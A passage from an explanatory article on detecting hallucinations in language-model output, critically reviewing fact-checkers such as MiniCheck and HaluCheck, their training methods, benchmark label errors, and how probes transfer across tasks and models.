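|---|---|---|---|
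| The loss is permanent unless treatment begins in childhood (false) | 0.96 | 0.03 | 0.96 |
| Some older people can recover vision in the weak eye (true) | 0.04 | 0.94 | 0.94 |

Given only the leaflet, the model accepts the false claim and rejects the true one, although it has correctly judged both against the leaflet. Retrieving the study as well does not solve the problem, because MiniCheck uses each claim's highest score across documents and so accepts both claims, even though they contradict each other. Guan and colleagues also found that adding the correct passage only partly undid the harm of a misleading sentence.

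Choosing reliable sources can be treated as a separate job, so that the fact-checking model only has to determine what those sources support. Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* describes a test of 15 language models on more than 6,000 claims rated by the fact-checking organisation PolitiFact. This separation works when someone has already collected trustworthy material, such as current treatment guidelines. On an open web search, the system also needs a way to detect when sources disagree. Ravi and colleagues leave conflicting and false documents to future work.

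### When the document leaves something out

The opposite mistake is to reject a true claim because the document does not mention it. The COVID-19 passage in HaluBench dates from March 2020 and mentions only the rRT-PCR test. An answer that also mentioned rapid antigen tests would be correct today, but under Lynx's instructions an answer must not add information beyond the document, so Lynx should return "FAIL".

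A fact-checking model can reject sound answers very often when the document it checks them against is short. Valjakka and colleagues' entailment classifier rejected 93% of one model's sound answers because the reference answers were brief.

The same problem affects benchmark labels. Tang and colleagues excluded FActScore, a set of biographies with human labels, because the annotators could look beyond the articles a detector would receive. Annotators could therefore label a claim "true" even though the supplied article didn't support it.

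In some applications, it is right to reject true claims that the source doesn't support. If an employee asks what the company handbook says about sick leave, a correct statement about national law that isn't in the handbook doesn't answer the question. Similarly, Ravi and colleagues don't have Lynx judge whether claims are true in the world, because a user's own documents may conflict with outside sources.

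If the goal is to find out whether a claim is true, a low score should lead to another search. MiniCheck makes this harder than necessary because its training merged two ANLI labels, one for claims that a text contradicts and one for claims that it neither confirms nor contradicts, into "unsupported". A system that kept the labels separate could correct contradicted claims and look for more evidence on the others. Tang and colleagues merged the labels partly because contradictions are rare in their benchmark.

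### When a claim loses its context

Checking sentences separately makes an error easier to locate, but many sentences do not make sense alone. "This is not considered overpopulation" is impossible to check without knowing what "this" refers to. Seo and colleagues showed a language model only the claims from their 14 datasets and removed the examples it labeled ambiguous or impossible to verify, about 42% of the total. This figure probably overstates the problem, because the accompanying document often makes the meaning clear.

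Rewriting each sentence so that it makes sense alone did not improve average accuracy when Tang and colleagues tested it on seven datasets. GPT-4 did the rewriting and changed between 11% and 57% of the claims in each dataset. Its average accuracy as a fact-checker stayed at 75.3%, while MiniCheck's fell from 74.7% to 74.1%. The researchers suggest that models can often guess the missing context, especially when the document was retrieved for that claim. They still expect rewriting to matter when searching for documents, since a query containing only "this" would find very little.

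Splitting sentences into single facts didn't help much either. GPT-4 improved by 0.3 points at twice the cost, and MiniCheck lost 1.4 points. This may be because a sentence passes only if every fact in it passes, so false alarms add up. If a checker wrongly rejects 5% of supported facts, and its mistakes are independent, it will reject a fully supported sentence with four facts about 19% of the time (1 − 0.95⁴).

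For a large prompted model, a better solution is to keep the text together and ask for a verdict on each sentence. This is the method that reduced GPT-4's costs. It was 72.3% accurate on interviews, compared with 71.4% for checking each sentence separately, and 79.7% accurate on council meetings, compared with 79.9%. The original MiniCheck can't use this method because it returns one score for each claim.

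### When people disagree about the label

Sometimes a model's answer is marked as an error only because the benchmark's label is wrong or because either answer is reasonable. In one case, a news article refers to a football club as "United", and the claim calls it the "Red Devils". A reader who knows that this is a nickname for Manchester United would accept the claim, but others might reject it.

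Seo and colleagues looked for wrong labels and ambiguous cases among 1,749 examples. They first ran four language models and kept the 40% of examples where at least one model disagreed with the human label. They then used other prompts to check whether the model's reasoning was complete and coherent, which left 344 examples for people to inspect. The inspectors classified 117 labels as wrong, 159 examples as ambiguous and only 68 as mistakes by the model. The wrong labels and ambiguous examples make up about 16% of the 1,749. The researchers warn against applying this figure to the original datasets, because they had already filtered and rebalanced the examples.

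Correcting the labels and removing the ambiguous examples changed the ranking. These are the macro F1 scores of four of the nine models that they compared:

| Model | Before corrections | After corrections | Ambiguous examples only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 76.0 | 86.0 | 26.7 |
| MiniCheck (7B) | 73.4 | 81.2 | 30.9 |
| o1 | 72.7 | 85.4 | 9.4 |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 59.0 | 67.2 | 13.5 |

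MiniCheck fell from second place to fifth. It had been ahead of o1 by 0.7 points and ended 4.2 points behind.

The scores on ambiguous examples are surprisingly low, since random guessing should do much better than 9.4. Seo and colleagues suggest that the datasets follow different conventions for unclear cases. This may be part of the reason, but how the examples were selected probably matters more. An example was included only if a language model had disagreed with its label. The scores use those same labels, so a model that reasons like the four used for selection will appear to fail.

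The selection of examples could also affect the corrected ranking. The comparison excluded the four models used for selection, but two of them, o3-mini and GPT-4o, come from the same developer as o1. People never checked the labels that all four models accepted, so some wrong labels may remain. The corrections could therefore favour o1 over MiniCheck. People did confirm every correction, so the wrong labels are a real problem, but the size of MiniCheck's fall is less certain.

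A fairer procedure would also inspect a random sample of the labels that no model disputed. For ambiguous claims, a benchmark could keep several labels instead of forcing a choice. *FaithBench* (2024) does this by adding "questionable" and "benign" to the usual "consistent" and "hallucinated".

### When newer models write the summaries

*FaithBench* tests detectors on summaries by ten language models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Human annotators marked the hallucinations, and detectors were right only about 50% of the time. This seems to suggest that the errors of newer models are very hard to detect.

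However, the benchmark contains only difficult cases. *FaithBench* selected its 75 articles from a larger collection because detectors had disagreed most about their summaries. This selection pushes scores towards 50%. If two detectors give opposite verdicts on every text, exactly one is right each time, so their average accuracy must be 50%, however good they are on other texts. *FaithBench* warns that its rankings do not apply to ordinary summaries.

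Other results show little sign that scores drop suddenly on text from newer generators. On LLM-AggreFact, MiniCheck scored 73.6% and 77.3% on the two sets of dialogue summaries written by large language models, and 69.9% and 74.3% on news summaries written by older, specialised systems. The source texts differ, so the comparison is rough, but it doesn't support the idea that text from newer models is always harder to check.

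Later judges also did much better on the difficult cases. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025) tested several models as judges with the same prompting method, FaithJudge, and found that accuracy depended heavily on the model. On FaithBench, o3-mini at its high reasoning setting reached a balanced accuracy of 84.0%, compared with 79.5% for GPT-4o and 60.8% for Llama 3.1 8B.

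Combining judges helped less. A majority vote of Qwen 2.5 72B, Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-4o reached 80.7%, only 1.2 points more than GPT-4o alone. If the three had made their mistakes independently, the vote would have reached roughly 86%, so they probably failed on many of the same summaries.

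## How is a small language model trained as a detector?

In *Teaching with Lies*, Pandit, Vinod and colleagues (2025) trained HaluCheck, a pair of small detectors built on Meta's Llama 3.2 models with 1 and 3 billion parameters. They used MiniCheck to choose and order training examples from HaluEval and from MedHallu, which Pandit had helped create. A "hallucination" here is any answer those benchmarks label as one, usually a false answer but sometimes a true one that misses the question.

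Supervised fine-tuning, the standard way to teach a model a new task, trains the model to make the right output for each prompt more probable. Pandit and colleagues instead used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the model to favour one of two outputs for each prompt. They expected a model to learn more from hard negatives, which are false answers that look plausible, than from ordinary mistakes.

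### A preference pair and its loss

A preference pair consists of a prompt x, a chosen output y₁ and a rejected output y₂. In one example, the question is whether induction chemotherapy has a role in managing nasopharyngeal carcinoma, a cancer of the upper throat. The chosen answer begins with a caveat that the evidence is not conclusive. The rejected answer includes the claim that the treatment plays a critical role in preventing metastasis in early-stage patients.

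DPO compares the model in training, π, with a frozen copy from before training, π₀. The loss for one pair is

L = −log σ( β [ (log π(y₁|x) − log π(y₂|x)) − (log π₀(y₁|x) − log π₀(y₂|x)) ] ).

- log π(y|x) is the log-probability that the model assigns to the output y after reading x. For a long answer, it is the sum over all the tokens.
- The first difference measures how strongly the model in training favours the chosen output. The second measures how strongly the original model favoured it. Subtracting one from the other leaves only the change due to training.
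- β sets how much a given change counts. HaluCheck's value is 0.1.
- σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns the result into a number between 0 and 1. The closer it is to 1, the smaller the loss.

In an invented example, the original model gives the true answer a log-probability of −40 and the false one −35, so the true answer's is 5 lower. After some training, the values are −38 and −41, so the true answer's is 3 higher. The difference has changed by 3 − (−5) = 8, and multiplying by β = 0.1 gives 0.8. Since σ(0.8) is 0.69, the loss is −log 0.69, or 0.37. Before training, the change was zero and the loss was log 2, or 0.69.

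The two values affect the loss only through the gap between them. If they had fallen to −45 and −48, the loss would still be 0.37, even though the true answer would have become less probable. The model can also widen the gap by using any feature that separates chosen from rejected answers. HaluEval's false answers are usually longer than its correct ones, so a preference for short answers would reduce the loss on many of its pairs.

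### Does HaluCheck learn from answers or from labels?

The chemotherapy example treats the two outputs as answers to a question, but Pandit and colleagues describe the outputs inconsistently. Their formal definition calls them the "factual" and "hallucinated" class completions, which suggests labels such as 0 and 1. Their diagram pairs a reference answer with a false one.

If the model were trained on labels, it would learn to give the right verdict on a candidate answer, which is the detection task itself. If it were trained on answers instead, it would learn to answer questions and then have to apply what it had learned to detection.

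Most of the details fit the reading that the outputs are answers rather than labels. The prompt, as defined in the paper, contains the context, the question and an instruction, but no candidate answer to judge. MiniCheck can score an answer, but a bare label contains no claim to check. The published algorithm also always uses the factual output as the chosen one. If the outputs were labels, this would teach the model to call everything factual, unless the code reverses the pair whenever the candidate is false.

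But if the outputs are answers, it is unclear why the training would produce a good detector. Developers normally use DPO on true and false answers to improve a generator. *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning* reports that hallucination rates fell in seven open models trained with a variant of this method, which first swaps the two responses in any pair where the chosen one is less factual than the rejected one. A better generator might also be a better judge, since Davidson and colleagues found that teaching models invented facts made them better at checking those facts. But HaluCheck is tested on questions it did not train on, so that result may not apply to it.

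Outsiders could not easily settle the question by inspecting HaluCheck. *HalluGuard* (Bergeron, Buhnila and colleagues, 2025), which describes a competing detector, reports that HaluCheck was not publicly available at the time.

### How MiniCheck scores and orders the false answers

Pandit and colleagues made 17,000 preference pairs from 9,000 examples in the part of MedHallu with software-generated questions and 8,000 from HaluEval. MiniCheck then scored each false answer with p, the probability that the context supports it. They treat false answers with high scores as hard to detect because those answers look well supported. The false claim about metastasis scored 0.43, while a cruder false answer, that chemotherapy has no role at all, scored 0.24.

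They discarded false answers with p below 0.25 and sorted the rest from easy to hard, an ordering called a curriculum. The cut-off probably removed a large share of the medical pairs. In MedHallu, the median score for false answers was 0.202 in the "easy" tier, 0.269 in "medium" and 0.294 in "hard", so more than half of the easy tier would fall below 0.25, and perhaps a little under half of the other two. It is unclear whether the 17,000 pairs were counted before or after this step.

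The sorting direction is also unclear. The algorithm and the appendix sort p from low to high, so training ends with the false answers that look best supported. The project page for *Teaching with Lies* describes the opposite order. One sentence in the paper is inconsistent, first calling low scores easier and then describing the easy cases as "high-grounding". Low to high is more likely, because the algorithm states it explicitly and it matches MedHallu's difficulty tiers, where the mean score rises from 0.303 for easy items to 0.391 for hard ones.

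The appendix gives the number of passes through the data as four in one place and 25 in another, with all the sorted batches in every pass. If so, each new pass returns to the easiest pairs after the model has already trained on the hardest, and "easy to hard" fully describes only the first pass.

### How MiniCheck's errors affect the order

When MiniCheck gives a high score to an answer labeled false, either the answer is a good hard negative, with an error too subtle for MiniCheck to detect, or the context supports the answer and the benchmark's label is wrong. In the second case, DPO trains the model to reject an acceptable answer.

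Whenever MiniCheck is better than guessing, sorting by p moves these wrong labels towards the end of each pass, just as choosing answers that fool a model concentrates wrong labels in a benchmark.

MiniCheck's score is also an odd measure of difficulty for these two benchmarks. Some of MedHallu's "hallucinated" answers are true but don't answer the question, and MiniCheck does not assess relevance. If the context supports such an answer, it gets a high score and counts as a very convincing hallucination. The problem with HaluEval is its short answers. Pandit and colleagues describe giving MiniCheck the false answer as the claim, but an answer such as "Labour Party" makes no claim without its question.

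They acknowledge that MiniCheck's mistakes could carry over into training. However, one of their experiments suggests that the real hard negatives among the high-scoring pairs help more than any wrong labels there hurt. When they removed false answers with scores above 0.75, the 3-billion-parameter model's average F1 fell from 0.756 to 0.712.

### HaluCheck's results on its own benchmarks

Pandit and colleagues tested HaluCheck on MedHallu's 1,000 expert-annotated questions and on 2,000 HaluEval items that they had kept out of training. The last row of the table, added for comparison, is based on the assumption that half of the answers are hallucinated.

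| Model | MedHallu F1 | MedHallu accuracy | HaluEval F1 | HaluEval accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 (1B) | 0.108 | 0.494 | 0.366 | 0.466 |
| HaluCheck (1B) | 0.664 | 0.527 | 0.611 | 0.468 |
| Llama 3.2 (3B) | 0.499 | 0.566 | 0.726 | 0.732 |
| HaluCheck (3B) | 0.759 | 0.782 | 0.753 | 0.767 |
| GPT-4o | 0.737 | 0.772 | 0.862 | 0.867 |
| Flag everything | 0.667 | 0.50 | 0.667 | 0.50 |

The claimed improvement of up to 24% matches the rise in the 3-billion-parameter model's average F1 from 0.612 to 0.756. Nearly all of that rise comes from the MedHallu benchmark.

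The smaller model's F1 on MedHallu rose from 0.108 to 0.664 because training made it flag almost every answer, whereas the untrained model had flagged fewer than one in ten. The trained model's precision of 0.511 implies a recall of about 0.95 and a false-positive rate of about 0.91. Its accuracy is only 0.527, and its F1 is slightly below that of a baseline that flags every answer, so the rise in F1 is no evidence that it learned to recognise hallucinations. On HaluEval, F1 rose by 0.245 while accuracy rose by 0.002.

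A model of this size may be too small for the task. Bergeron and colleagues list a balanced accuracy of 50.3% for the untrained 1-billion-parameter Llama on LLM-AggreFact, where random guessing scores 50%. They chose a 4-billion-parameter model for HalluGuard because earlier research had found that models with 3 billion parameters or fewer learn poorly from the reasoning of much larger ones.

The larger HaluCheck clearly outperforms the all-positive baseline. Judging by its F1 and precision on MedHallu, it caught about 69% of the hallucinations and wrongly flagged about 13% of the answers without hallucinations.

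Its gain on HaluEval is smaller and less certain. Pandit and colleagues report the F1 as 0.753 in two tables and 0.733 in another, with the same precision and accuracy each time. The lower value is probably correct, because on a balanced test set, a precision of 0.857 and an F1 of 0.733 imply the reported accuracy of 0.767, whereas an F1 of 0.753 would imply 0.780. An F1 of 0.733 is only 0.007 above the untrained model's, but accuracy still rose by 3.5 percentage points.

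HaluCheck's accuracy on HaluEval is also well below the 93.3% that a simple character-count rule gets on that benchmark's questions, so it is not a strong result for a trained detector. If the test items came from the question-answering task, as their number suggests, HaluCheck made little use of the length cue.

### Did HaluCheck see the medical abstract?

The largest reported gain, on MedHallu, depends on a comparison that may not be fair. In the original MedHallu tests, models did much better when the prompt included the research abstract. The baseline scores in *Teaching with Lies* match those Pandit and colleagues published with MedHallu for prompts without the abstract.

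| Model | Baseline F1 in the HaluCheck comparison | MedHallu F1 without abstract | MedHallu F1 with abstract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 (3B) | 0.499 | 0.499 | 0.734 |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 0.522 | 0.522 | 0.797 |
| Qwen2.5 (14B) | 0.619 | 0.619 | 0.852 |
| GPT-4o | 0.737 | 0.737 | 0.877 |

The precision figures for these models also match. Yet Pandit and colleagues define HaluCheck's prompt as a context, a question and an instruction. If the "context" in the MedHallu tests was the abstract, HaluCheck was given information that the other models lacked.

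If HaluCheck was given the abstract, its F1 of 0.759 is only 0.025 above that of the untrained Llama 3.2 with the abstract, and far below GPT-4o's 0.877. If HaluCheck worked without the abstract, the result is much more impressive, because F1 rose by 0.26 and a model with 3 billion parameters slightly outperformed GPT-4o, also without the abstract.

The paper is unclear about which of these happened, but the HaluEval results give weak evidence of how large the real gain is. GPT-4o's accuracy on HaluEval is 86.7%, close to the 87.9% that Ravi and colleagues reported when they supplied the passage, so the HaluEval baselines may have had the passage too. On that benchmark, HaluCheck's advantage over its starting model is small.

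The test items also differ. The published MedHallu scores cover all 10,000 items, while HaluCheck's test used only the 1,000 expert-annotated questions. Scores can differ between the two sets, as they did for DeepSeek's distilled Llama model. A fair comparison would run the untrained Llama and HaluCheck on the same items with the same prompt, once with the abstract and once without.

No later version seems to have cleared this up. The project page for *Teaching with Lies* repeats the same scores, and in December 2025 DBLP, a computer-science bibliography, listed the paper only as a preprint.

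### Do the order and the harder negatives matter?

Comparisons between versions of HaluCheck are more informative, because all the versions presumably used the same test prompt. Pandit and colleagues changed one part of the training at a time.

They first replaced the easy-to-hard order with random sampling. The larger model's F1 fell from 0.759 to 0.694 on MedHallu and from 0.753 to 0.631 on HaluEval. The untrained model's F1 on HaluEval was 0.726, so DPO with random sampling made the model worse on that benchmark.

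The order may matter that much, but the random version might also have included different pairs, since Pandit and colleagues describe the change as replacing "random selection" of negatives. The cut-off alone explains little of the difference. When they kept the sorting but included every pair, the average F1 was 0.743, compared with 0.756 for the chosen range and about 0.66 for the random version.

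The advantage of the 0.25 cut-off is also uncertain. Including every pair reduced MedHallu accuracy from 0.782 to 0.770, which is within the margin of error of about ±0.026 for a test of 1,000 items. Pandit and colleagues also seem to have used the expert-annotated questions both to monitor training and to report the final scores. Choosing the best of four ranges on the test items tends to inflate that range's score.

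To test the hard negatives themselves, Pandit and colleagues next had a language model answer the questions and used its wrong answers as the rejected outputs. With these, the larger model got an F1 of 0.691 and an accuracy of 0.717 on MedHallu, while HaluCheck's accuracy was 0.782. The table for this experiment lists HaluCheck's F1 as 0.729, but the 0.759 reported elsewhere agrees better with its precision and accuracy.

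The deliberately written false answers therefore seem to help, but by less than the headline gain. Training on ordinary wrong answers alone raised F1 from the untrained model's 0.499 to 0.691, about three quarters of the total gain, if the two scores are comparable at all. The ordinary answers also had median MiniCheck scores of about 0.2. If the same cut-off applied to them, it would have removed more than half, leaving less data for the model trained on them.

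### Supervised fine-tuning as a comparison

Pandit and colleagues did not train a version of HaluCheck with supervised fine-tuning, so their results can't show whether DPO was necessary. Other developers have compared the two methods for detectors that check answers against a document, and they use "hallucination" to mean content that the document does not support.

HalluGuard is trained on preference pairs that are closer to its final task. Each output in a pair is a complete verdict on a claim, with reasoning and a justification. A Qwen model with 32 billion parameters wrote the chosen outputs, and one with 0.6 billion wrote the rejected ones. Bergeron and colleagues removed any pair in which the larger model's verdict disagreed with the intended label. They also kept a pair only if two other models preferred the larger model's output, which left 75,360 pairs.

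Training a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model with ORPO raised its balanced accuracy on LLM-AggreFact from 73.8% to 75.7%. ORPO combines supervised fine-tuning on the chosen output with a penalty for favouring the rejected one. With supervised fine-tuning alone, balanced accuracy was 48.1%.

Bergeron and colleagues take that gap as evidence that preference training is crucial. More likely, the fine-tuned model often produced output in the wrong format. Their scoring counts any such output as an error, while a model that always returned the same valid label would get 50%. It is otherwise hard to see why training on good examples from a larger model would do so much harm to a model that scored 73.8% without training.

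In *Hallucination Self-Play*, Yang, Liang and colleagues (2026) used supervised fine-tuning to train a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on RAGTruth, whose annotators had marked the unsupported spans in each answer. The model's average F1 on RAGTruth's test set was 78.9, compared with 74.5 for GPT-4o with step-by-step reasoning. The fine-tuned model had the advantage of training on the same dataset, but the result shows that a simple method can produce a competitive detector when good human labels are available.

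### Reinforcement learning with a changing generator

Yang and colleagues then improved the fine-tuned model with reinforcement learning. In this method, a model produces several outputs for the same prompt, each output receives a numerical reward, and training makes the better-rewarded outputs more probable. Their system trains a generator of false answers alongside the detector, starting both from the same model:

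1. The generator writes an answer that the document should not support.
2. The detector judges this answer ten times. The generator's reward is the share of wrong verdicts, so an answer that the detector catches three times out of ten earns 0.7. An answer that it never catches earns nothing, because the detector could not learn from it.
3. The generator gets this reward only if its answer omits the correct answer or names something that appears in neither the question nor the document. Refusals and empty replies receive a penalty.
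4. The detector trains on the new false answers and on sound ones, with a reward for each correct verdict.

One round of this raised the fine-tuned model's average F1 on RAGTruth from 78.9 to 80.5.

The check in the third step was essential. Without it, the generator learned to write sound answers, which the detector did not flag as hallucinations. Yang and colleagues inspected ten outputs from the generator trained without the check and found no hallucinations, compared with nine out of ten with the check. The samples are tiny, but the difference is very large. The experiment is an extreme example of what can go wrong with HaluCheck's ordering, since a search for the "false" answers that best fool a checker can find true ones.

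Training difficulty also has to change as the detector improves. In a separate test on LLM-AggreFact, Yang and colleagues began with a fine-tuned 4-billion-parameter detector whose macro F1 was 82.5. With a generator that kept learning, the score rose to 83.8 after one round and 84.4 after two. With a fixed generator, it rose to 83.3 and then fell to 73.6. HaluCheck's curriculum is fixed before training begins, so it cannot adapt to the detector's progress. FaithLens, another small detector, scored higher in the same comparison, at 86.4, with the help of training examples from a much larger model.

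### Rewards for finding the false span

The detectors above are trained on a verdict about the whole answer, so they can receive the full reward for a correct verdict reached for the wrong reason. *SOPO* (2026) describes a detector that marks hallucinated spans and is rewarded by the F1 score of its markings. For example, in the answer "Paris, founded in 1887", only the last three words are unsupported. If the detector marks all four words and the score counts words, its precision is 3/4, its recall is 1 and its reward is 0.86. A reward based only on the overall verdict would be 1. For an answer with no hallucinations, the reward is 1 if the detector marks nothing and 0 if it marks anything.

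The detector can revise its answer over several turns, and its final reward is the average of the rewards from those turns. A detector that gets 0.5 on the first turn and 1 on the second receives 0.75, while one that is right immediately receives 1. This encourages the detector to correct mistakes early.

Such detailed rewards need detailed labels, and RAGTruth's labels may not be good enough. *Retromorphic Testing with Hierarchical Verification for Hallucination Detection in RAG* (2026) reports that RAGTruth's original annotations miss many hallucinated spans. When a detector correctly marks one of these spans, it loses reward, so training makes it less likely to mark similar errors.

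## Does a detector work on data it was not trained on?

Most trained detectors learn from a benchmark, but people use them on other text. Developers therefore test a detector on a dataset it has not seen and present a good score as evidence that it generalises. Such a test can change four things, and each causes a different problem.

A new dataset can have a different question format, way of producing false answers and set of labelling rules. A new subject, such as law instead of medicine, requires different knowledge. A new generator makes different mistakes, and if the detector is a probe, it also has to work with different activations. A new base rate of false answers doesn't change the detector's output for any given answer, but it changes how often a flagged answer is false.

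Several of these usually change together. When a detector trained on MedHallu is tested on HaluEval's questions, the subject changes from medicine to general knowledge, the model that generated the false answers changes from Qwen2.5-14B to ChatGPT, and the typical correct answer shrinks from a few sentences to a name or a date. The labelling rules also change between datasets, so in this section a "hallucination" is whatever the dataset labels as one.

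### HaluCheck's zero-shot claim

Pandit and colleagues tested the 3-billion-parameter HaluCheck on three parts of HaluBench, without further training or changes to the prompt. They took the GPT-3.5 scores from tests by Ravi and colleagues, which are also the source of the GPT-4o row added here for comparison. The figures are percentage accuracy, and guessing gets 50%.

| | DROP | COVID-QA | PubMedQA | Average |
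|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 (3B), untrained | 52.5 | 56.1 | 55.2 | 54.6 |
| HaluCheck (3B) | 57.3 | 62.5 | 57.7 | 59.2 |
| GPT-3.5 | 57.2 | 56.7 | 62.8 | 58.9 |
| GPT-4o | 84.3 | 95.0 | 82.1 | 87.1 |

The average gain over the untrained model is 4.6 points, which is probably not due to chance. Each part has 1,000 answers, so the margin of error for a difference between two models is about 4.3 points if their mistakes are independent. The gains on DROP and COVID-QA exceed that margin, but the 2.5-point gain on PubMedQA doesn't.

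The abstract of *Teaching with Lies* claims that HaluCheck significantly outperforms larger state-of-the-art models in zero-shot tests. The only larger model in this comparison is GPT-3.5, which was far from the state of the art by 2025, and HaluCheck's average is only 0.3 points higher. HaluCheck's score is also much closer to what guessing would achieve than to GPT-4o's score. Pandit and colleagues give no results for RAGTruth or FinanceBench, the other two parts of HaluBench that HaluCheck was not trained on.

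The PubMedQA part of HaluBench may not be new to HaluCheck, whose medical training questions came from PubMedQA's software-generated group. If HaluBench drew on that group too, some test questions could have been in the training data. If it drew on the 1,000 expert-annotated questions, none were in the training data, but Pandit and colleagues used those questions to monitor training. They report no check for overlap. Overlap would normally raise the score, though, and HaluCheck improved least on this part.

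HaluCheck was right 78.2% of the time on MedHallu and 57.7% of the time on HaluBench's PubMedQA answers, although both sets cover the same kind of medical research. GPT-4o wrote HaluBench's false answers by altering correct ones, while Qwen2.5-14B wrote MedHallu's under different instructions. Much of what HaluCheck learned therefore seems to apply specifically to MedHallu's false answers rather than to medical errors in general.

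### Training on one benchmark and testing on the other

Pandit and colleagues also trained versions of HaluCheck on only one of its two benchmarks. The table gives the accuracy of each version on both benchmarks.

| Training data | MedHallu accuracy | HaluEval accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.566 | 0.732 |
| MedHallu only | 0.784 | 0.593 |
| HaluEval only | 0.644 | 0.793 |
| Both | 0.782 | 0.767 |

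Training on MedHallu alone made the model much worse on HaluEval than it had been with no training, mainly because it wrongly flagged twice as many sound answers. On a balanced test set, the precision and F1 scores imply that the untrained model caught 71% of the hallucinations and wrongly flagged 25% of the sound answers, while the trained model caught 69% and wrongly flagged 50%.

One possible cause is that HaluEval's correct answers do not resemble the research conclusions that MedHallu labels as correct. A model that had learned to associate correctness with such conclusions would tend to flag an answer like "U.S. Highway 60". Pandit and colleagues similarly suggest that the model overfitted to MedHallu's style and content.

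Transfer looks better in the other direction, where training on HaluEval raised MedHallu accuracy from 0.566 to 0.644, but the 0.566 is doubtful. The untrained model's F1 and precision imply an accuracy of about 0.61 on a balanced set, which would cut the gain to three or four points. The comparison is also unfair if only HaluCheck, the trained model, received the medical abstract. The untrained model scored about 0.75 with the abstract, so in that case training on HaluEval lowered accuracy on MedHallu too.

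The version trained on both benchmarks does well on both, but this isn't transfer, because its training data includes examples from each benchmark. Pandit and colleagues conclude that a detector needs diverse training examples. Their figures support this but don't show whether two benchmarks are diverse enough to help with a third. The HaluBench results suggest that the benefit is small.

### Moving a probe to a new subject

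Probes might transfer better than a fine-tuned classifier. If a model's activations contain a general sign that it is making something up, a probe that finds this sign in trivia answers should also find it in legal ones. In *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, Vaddi and Vaddi (2026) tested this idea on "hallucination neurons", a small set of units in a language model whose activity predicts its errors.

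The researchers asked five open models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, 1,000 questions from each of six datasets. They measured how much each neuron in the models' feed-forward layers contributed to the model's next step by multiplying its activation by the size of its outgoing weights. They then trained a logistic regression to predict wrong answers from these values. The training penalised every non-zero coefficient, so the classifier used only a few of the several hundred thousand neurons. They tested each classifier on all six datasets.

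The average AUROC was 0.783 when training and test questions came from the same dataset and 0.563 when they came from different ones. The classifiers therefore lost more than three quarters of their advantage over guessing. Vaddi and Vaddi conclude that hallucination has no universal neural signature and that different kinds of knowledge involve different neurons.

The drop is large and appeared in all five models, but the six "domains" differ in task as well as subject. Only TriviaQA is ordinary factual question answering. In the financial dataset, the model labels the sentiment of a sentence; in the moral one, it judges behaviour; and in the programming one, it decides whether code contains a vulnerability. A "hallucination" in the financial dataset is a wrong sentiment label, which most people would call a misclassification.

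A classifier can predict such errors without detecting anything like fabrication. For example, if a model labels too many neutral financial sentences "positive", its errors cluster among its "positive" answers. Any neuron that is active when the model answers "positive" then helps to predict those errors, but it would be useless for predicting errors on trivia questions.

Random variation in which neurons are selected also weakens the argument about different neurons. When Vaddi and Vaddi retrained a classifier on the same data with different random seeds, it selected a different set of neurons each time. The average Jaccard similarity between two selections (the number of shared neurons divided by the number that appear in either) was 0.467. For two sets of equal size, about 64% of the neurons in one would also appear in the other. Some differences between the neurons selected for law and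 for trivia could therefore arise even if both subjects shared a common signal.

In *When the Wrong Key Wins*, Tong, Bai and colleagues (2026) changed the subject of the questions but kept the task the same. Their detector is for questions with two candidate answers. In one example, the model must choose whether Eric Clapton or Rod Stewart recorded for Warner Bros. Records but was not associated with the act All-Stars. It chooses Clapton, who was associated with the All-Stars. Tong and colleagues suggest that "Warner Bros. Records" is so strongly associated with Clapton in the model that it neglects the other clue.

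The detector looks for this pattern in two stages:

1. It neutralises each key phrase in turn and measures how much the model's preference between the two candidates changes.
2. It removes an influential phrase and repeats the measurement on the phrases that remain.

Removing the misleading phrase often moves the model towards the other candidate if its original answer was wrong, but usually just makes it less certain if the answer was right. A classifier learns to tell these patterns apart.

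Tong and colleagues trained the classifier on questions about scientists, froze it, and tested it on questions about athletes, musicians and buildings. With Llama-3.1-8B as the generator, the classifier's AUROC was 0.931 on the new questions and 0.794 on the full set of questions about scientists, so the new questions were probably easier for this method. They also have the same two-candidate format as the training questions and were written with the help of generative AI tools.

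The same experiment included Azaria and Mitchell's probe, whose AUROC fell from 0.657 on scientists to a weak 0.612 on the new subjects. The probe still kept about 70% of its small advantage over guessing, compared with about 22% in Vaddi and Vaddi's tests. The comparison is rough because the two studies use different probes and models, but it suggests that changing the people and topics lowers performance less than changing the task.

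### Moving a detector to a new generator

A probe faces a more basic problem when the generator changes, because a number's position in a list of activations has meaning only within the model that produced it. The hundredth number in Llama's list has no particular connection to the hundredth in Qwen's, and the lists may not be the same length. There is no reason to expect a probe that learned weights for Llama's list to work on Qwen's.

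Deng, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *CHORD*, confirmed this in a pilot experiment with five pairs of models. They trained a small neural network on one model's activations and tested it on another's, padding the shorter lists of activations with zeros. Its AUROC was between 0.47 and 0.52, which is no better than guessing.

They then tried features based on relations within each model. They cut the activations into blocks, one for each combination of layer, token and segment of the list, and measured the distances between blocks. They used these distances as weights when averaging the blocks into a summary of the answer. These summaries raised AUROC to between 0.69 and 0.73. Relations between tokens alone gave 0.62 to 0.67, and those between layers alone gave 0.56 to 0.60.

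The relational summaries also agreed better across models. For each of 5,000 questions, Deng and colleagues found the ten most similar questions in each model. The two lists overlapped by 3% to 11% with raw activations and by 15% to 30% with the full relational summaries. Random lists would overlap by about 0.2%. It isn't entirely clear why the method works, because each summary is still an average of activations in the model's own arrangement, and the distances change only the weights in that average.

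The full CHORD detector learns the relations instead of using fixed formulas. Deng and colleagues trained it on models from two families, such as Qwen and Ministral, and tested it on a third, such as Llama. On the six Llama and Qwen models, its average AUROC over seven benchmarks ranged from 0.79 to 0.83. Azaria and Mitchell's probe scored 0.51 or 0.52 in the same setup.

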